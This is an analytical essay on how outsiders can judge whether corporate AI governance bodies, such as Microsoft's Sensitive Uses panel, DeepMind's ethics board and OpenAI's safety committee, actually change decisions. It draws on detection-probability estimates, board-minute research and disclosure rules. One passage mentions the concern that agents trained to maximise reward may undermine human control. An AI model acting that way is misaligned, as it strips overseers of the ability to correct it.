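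Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel placed limits on the company's Custom Neural Voice, which could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before allowing a full release in February 2021. Microsoft had to verify that the people whose voices it copied had consented, and trained staff had to approve each sale. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, confirmed this account. She did not say when the product team had wanted to launch, so the two years may include time when the software was not ready.

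Like the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft shared, all these committees belonged to management, so their decisions show companies restraining themselves.

Reuters described the committees as they were in 2021, and their powers may have changed since. Bove (2023) reported later cuts at Microsoft in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, but cuts to an ethics team do not show that Microsoft abolished the Sensitive Uses panel.

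### DeepMind's attempt to govern itself

DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought a stronger body than a staff committee. Before the sale, the two companies reportedly signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google, which relays an article in the magazine *1843*, the agreement would give an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If this is accurate, the board would have been a true governance body. But the description of its powers comes from one unnamed person, and its membership was only rumoured.

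DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. They wanted an independent legal structure for sensitive research, and Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* reports that the founders favoured the kind nonprofits use. In spring 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

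The end of the talks is easier to believe than the details of the earlier agreement, though both reports rely on unnamed sources. Many employees heard the announcement and could have contradicted the *Journal*, while few people would have seen the contract. The talks suggest that DeepMind's leaders thought they needed more independence than they had. Google's refusal does not prove that the ethics board lacked power, because the 2014 agreement may have remained in force.

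Google DeepMind also has internal safety councils, which are staff committees like Lemonaid. For 2025 and 2026, the most useful evidence would be a council's dated decision and the release plan it changed. A change in leadership does not provide that evidence. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of the laboratory's leaders, as saying that it must work with "absolute intention and velocity". His remark may indicate the company's priorities, but it does not show what a council approved or refused.

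### Weighing press reports against published records

| Decision | Who confirmed it | Motive for confirming it | Evidence of the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon rules out face matching on cameras (2019) | Axon and its board, publicly | Both looked responsible | Weak: an option under consideration |
| Axon pauses armed drones (2022) | Axon and the members who resigned | Opposed interests | Strong: Axon's own announcement |
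| Google refuses credit scoring (2020) | A named committee member | Google looked responsible | Moderate: a client's request |
| Google blocks 13 emotions (by 2021) | Two named officials | Google looked responsible | Moderate: officials described the plan |
| Microsoft restricts voice copying (2021) | A named official | Microsoft looked responsible | Moderate: software existed, but no launch date |
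| Google ends DeepMind's autonomy talks (2021) | Unnamed people | Unknown | Moderate: reports of long negotiations |

The officials who spoke to Reuters were named, and named sources are usually better than unnamed ones because they risk their reputations if they are wrong. But these officials were describing their own committees while the EU was drafting its AI Act, and examples of successful self-restraint helped their companies argue for the flexible rules they wanted. Critics already suspected such motives. After Google dropped an outside AI ethics board in 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner described such efforts as "ethics-washing", a show for the public or lawmakers, in Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019).

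The officials probably did not invent the refusals, since colleagues and clients could have contradicted them, but they may have chosen the most flattering examples. A complaint from the rejected client, or from a salesperson who lost a commission, would have been better evidence that the committee had overruled someone. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) carries the same Reuters investigation, so it does not independently confirm the officials' account.

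The drone dispute has the strongest record because people with opposed interests described the same events. Axon and the former members disagreed about whether the drones were a good idea, but they agreed that the board had objected and that the project had then stopped. The statement of June 2022, which carries nine names including Friedman's, also helps correct a 2025 Associated Press report that he and seven other members had resigned.

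## How to read the absence of known interventions

Outsiders know how Axon's ethics board voted because most of its members resigned and then published their account. OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Trust have left no such record, and some critics treat the lack of examples as proof that such bodies do nothing. In October 2025, for example, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen as saying there was no evidence of OpenAI's nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

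In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, Weissman himself makes a narrower claim, that there has been "no evidence whatsoever" of the nonprofit exerting control since November 2023. The nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman that month, which was plainly an attempt to control the business, so "ever" is too strong, but the narrower claim is harder to dispute.

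Weissman added that all the evidence pointed the other way, citing the "rushed" launch of the video generator Sora 2 and the announcement that ChatGPT would generate erotica. The nonprofit did not stop either product, but these examples don't show whether its directors objected, agreed or never discussed them. Weissman also asked whether anyone could imagine the nonprofit pursuing a strategy that contradicted OpenAI's business interests. The question is fair, but it reflects how unlikely he already thought an intervention was and adds no new evidence.

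The absence of known interventions could mean that these bodies hardly ever change a decision, or that they change decisions without anyone outside learning of it. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating how often a real intervention would become public.

### When silence counts as evidence

TASO's briefing on process tracing borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. If you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you have strong evidence that the pocket is empty, because you would almost certainly have felt a coin. Finding no sign of a veto on a company's blog is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

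Suppose a governance body intervened five times, and each intervention had an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that all five stayed secret is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stayed secret would be about 3%.

The table also shows how the absence of known interventions should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought five interventions were as likely as none.

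| Chance that each intervention becomes public | Chance that all five stay secret | Belief in the five interventions after hearing of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 10% | 59% | 37% |
| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

In every row, the absence of known interventions is evidence that none occurred, so it is wrong to dismiss Weissman's argument completely. This evidence is very weak in the first row and close to conclusive in the last.

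The calculation assumes that each intervention becomes public or stays secret independently of the others, but one lawsuit or one former director's account could reveal all five. If there were a 50% chance that all five became public together and otherwise all five stayed secret, the chance of silence would be 50% instead of 3%, and belief would fall only to 33%. Real cases probably lie between these two, so silence is weaker evidence than in the table.

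TASO also distinguishes unavailable evidence from contrary evidence. Unavailable evidence limits how confident a researcher can be that an explanation is true. Without the minutes of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), nobody outside the company can be very confident that the committee changed a release, however plausible that explanation is. Minutes showing that the committee approved ten releases in a row without asking a question would be contrary evidence, which counts directly against the claim.

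Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, recommend working out how the people involved decide whether to leave traces. If the theory implies that they had reason to leave none, missing traces are little evidence against it. The absence of known interventions therefore does little to refute the theory that directors restrain management through private, cooperative discussion. It counts more against the theory that they regularly fight the chief executive and win, because some of the losers would complain.

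### A vetoed launch, a removed executive and a quiet condition

Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte also suggest looking for evidence about the same behaviour in other settings. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analysed the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of issues. At that rate, a safety committee that considered 40 matters a year would disagree with management about once a year, so five interventions in two years would be a lot for an ordinary board. A committee set up to question safety decisions might disagree more often.

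Those boards asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's position in 63% of meetings. Someone who saw only the votes would have missed most of this activity, though a request for information is usually not an intervention.

The same research offers rare evidence of how often outsiders miss the removal of an executive. In a summary of an earlier version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that four chief executives left during the period and that the board clearly forced out at least two of them, which nobody could have known from public information. Outsiders could therefore have recognised at most half of the forced departures. Four departures are too few to give a reliable rate, and the heads of Israeli state companies get less press attention than Altman. A reasonable guess is that the forced exit of a leading AI developer's chief executive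 would have a 95% chance of becoming known. For a less famous executive who agrees to leave quietly, even 50% may be too high.

A vetoed launch is harder to detect because outsiders have to learn both that the company stopped the launch and that a governance body made it do so. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public, but any part the SSC may have had in it did not. Suppose outsiders learn of 60% of cancelled launches and, when a governance body vetoed a launch they know was cancelled, learn of its role 30% of the time. They would then detect 18% of vetoes. For models that nobody outside the company has heard of, the first figure might be 20%, which would reduce the detection rate to 6%.

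The interventions hardest to see from outside are conditions that a governance body quietly attaches to an approval. A committee might clear a model provided that staff first repeat a test or tighten a filter. The model then ships with one more safeguard, and its system card lists the safeguard but not who asked for it. The chance that outsiders would learn of such a condition seems to be about 5%. Conditions set by state attorneys general are the exception, since those in Delaware and California published theirs.

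If the SSC had vetoed one well-known launch and set four quiet conditions, the chance that outsiders would know of none of these interventions would be 0.82 × 0.95⁴, or about 67%. If it had forced out a senior executive instead of setting one of the four conditions, the chance would fall to about 35%. All the inputs are guesses, and a reader who thinks OpenAI leaks constantly would use higher chances of disclosure. But they suggest that the absence of known interventions is good evidence that the SSC has not repeatedly forced out senior executives, and only weak evidence that it does not intervene mostly by setting conditions.

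### Why so little becomes public

Most reasons an intervention might not become public are ordinary. Boards keep their minutes confidential, legal privilege protects lawyers' advice to directors, and details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Non-disclosure terms like those at Axon can be even more restrictive, because they hide the very cases in which a board persuaded the company to drop something early.

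Directors also have a reason to keep quiet, since executives may tell them less after a leak. Employees are more likely to speak out when management ignores a committee than when the committee gets its way, because in the second case they have nothing to complain about.

OpenAI's management may not want to admit that directors overruled it. But since at least the summer of 2026, the company has needed a good example of its safety committee at work, and it has not offered one. This is modest evidence against frequent interventions, and it gets a little stronger the longer OpenAI is under investigation without giving an example.

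Known interventions are not typical, because conflicts that end in dismissals, resignations or lawsuits are much more likely to become public. Suppose a group of boards intervenes 100 times. In 95 of those cases management complies, and each has a 2% chance of becoming known. The other five end in open conflict, and each has an 80% chance. Outsiders would expect to hear of about two of the quiet cases and four of the conflicts. Open conflicts would make up about two-thirds of known interventions, but only 5% of all interventions.

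This selection effect may partly explain why governance bodies appear to act only in a crisis. Musk had a reason to put the November 2023 firing before a jury, but no one has a reason to sue over a launch that a committee delayed by a week with management's consent. The known cases therefore can't show that interventions usually end badly. They also don't show that many interventions succeed quietly, because the known cases would be the same if none did.

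### Plans that change before anyone objects

The hardest cases to detect are anticipated reactions, in which a developer changes a decision because it expects the body to object. These involve no vote, refusal or argument, so even a leak of the complete minutes would not reveal the body's influence.

Political scientists have argued for decades about the same problem in studies of the US Congress. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings on regulatory agencies and concluded that the agencies did as they liked. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that the more effective the "club behind the door", the less often Congress has to use it. Hearings would be rare if Congress had no control over an agency, but also if it had so much control that the agency never strayed.

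Weingast and Moran proposed checking whether an agency's conduct changes when its overseers do, using the example of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a favoured consumer law when the senators on its oversight subcommittee were more supportive of consumer activism, as measured by a liberal pressure group's ratings. After the 1976 election, nearly all the members changed, and the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 within two years, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The new members then halted several of the FTC's most controversial investigations. On their account, the new committee was reversing its predecessor's policy, and the agency had been obedient all along.

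Wikisum's *Moe*, an unofficial summary of a 1987 critique by the political scientist Terry Moe, faults theories of congressional control for assuming that Congress is in control and then illustrating how the control might work, which shows only that control is possible. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies because Congress may legislate if the agencies don't change course, but Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, write that the debate continues. The question is still open for Congress after decades of public hearings, so a few years of confidential meetings are unlikely to settle it for AI developers.

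A claim of anticipated reaction is difficult to refute because its supporters can treat any objection by the SSC as evidence that it is strong, and a lack of objections as evidence that management fears it. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* discusses a notorious example of this reasoning. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, took the absence of sabotage on the US west coast as a sign that a secret group of saboteurs was waiting to strike. Such a group might well have waited, but the absence of sabotage was even more likely if there was no group.

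Suppose a powerless board committee would have a 98% chance of going a year without a recorded objection, and a committee that management feared would have a 70% chance. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that management feared the committee should lower that to about 23% after a year with no recorded objection. A strong committee can go a year without recording one, but that can't count as evidence of its strength.

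Evidence for anticipated reaction has to come from management's side. The best evidence would be two versions of a launch plan and a message in which a manager says the committee would never accept the first. The second version would add a safeguard and be dated a few days before a scheduled review. Without the message, the revision is much weaker evidence, because people finish all kinds of work just before a meeting. A researcher could then look at what changed. Burdensome revisions that match members' known objections are better evidence than corrected figures and tidier slides.

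Attempts to avoid a committee are also revealing. If managers described a major release as a minor update so that directors would not examine it, they must have thought the directors could cause trouble. But the claim would be much weaker if drafts stayed the same before every review, even after members had made their objections clear.

In the board minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. Managers would present a single option if they had already removed everything the directors disliked, but also if they expected approval for whatever they proposed. Only the earlier drafts, not the final papers, would show which had happened.

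Weingast and Moran's method could also work for AI developers, because the membership of their governance bodies changes. Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September 2026, thinks that training agents to get as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control. A researcher could check whether the plans OpenAI sent to the committee after he joined dealt with that risk more thoroughly. But the Hugging Face attack and the September incident gave management reason to address the risk regardless of who sat on the committee. A change of membership in a quieter period would be a better test.

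### What disclosure duties would reveal

The public would learn more about models than about boards from most existing disclosure duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Williams and Freund compare these quarterly reports with Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such a document can establish what a company knew about a model on a given date, which helps to reconstruct management's plan, but it need not mention that a director objected. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also builds on developers' own safety frameworks, so it is likely to have the same gap unless those frameworks require a record of board decisions.

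An audit could provide better evidence of whether a governance body had intervened. Williams and Freund write that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a third party check each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. If the reviewer checked the cases where the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report, it could easily find a missing approval. But a completed approval would look the same whether the trustees signed the first draft or sent it back twice. A state audit law would reveal interventions only if it required the auditor to examine earlier drafts and report what changed.

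Securities rules are most useful for exposing the removal of executives and open disagreements among directors. A company with publicly traded shares in the United States must normally report the departure of its chief executive or a director within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also describe the disagreement, so a resignation like those at Axon would leave an official record. But these requirements might not cover resignations by Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors of the company, or by Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. A delayed launch would appear in a filing only if it mattered enough to investors, and the company could still leave out who had insisted on the delay.

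Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and can examine its models and safeguards over time. They could compare what staff planned before a committee met with what staff did afterwards, which outsiders can't do. Altman has promised outside researchers access to models, but that doesn't include access to board meetings. To show whether a committee had changed a release, evaluators would need permission to record the planned launch date and safeguards before each committee meeting, and to publish the comparison later.

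The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026, deals with boards more directly. It has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems they find.

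If the companies follow the accord, it should create dated records of an auditor's report, the committee's response and the repair. A researcher who obtained all three could see whether management had already planned the repair or made it only after the committee insisted. The accord would also give directors a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive, which OpenAI's old board badly lacked.

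But none of the four layers is a report to the public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that it is one page long. The accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, so one company's auditor might examine the committee's decisions while another's looked only at software. For now, the accord makes evidence of an intervention more likely to exist, but outsiders are hardly more likely to see it.

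The signatories could have each auditor publish an annual count of the releases that the board committee refused, delayed or allowed only on conditions. The count would reflect conditions set privately, which now have perhaps a 5% chance of becoming public. A count of zero would therefore be much stronger evidence for Weissman's claim than the current absence of known interventions.
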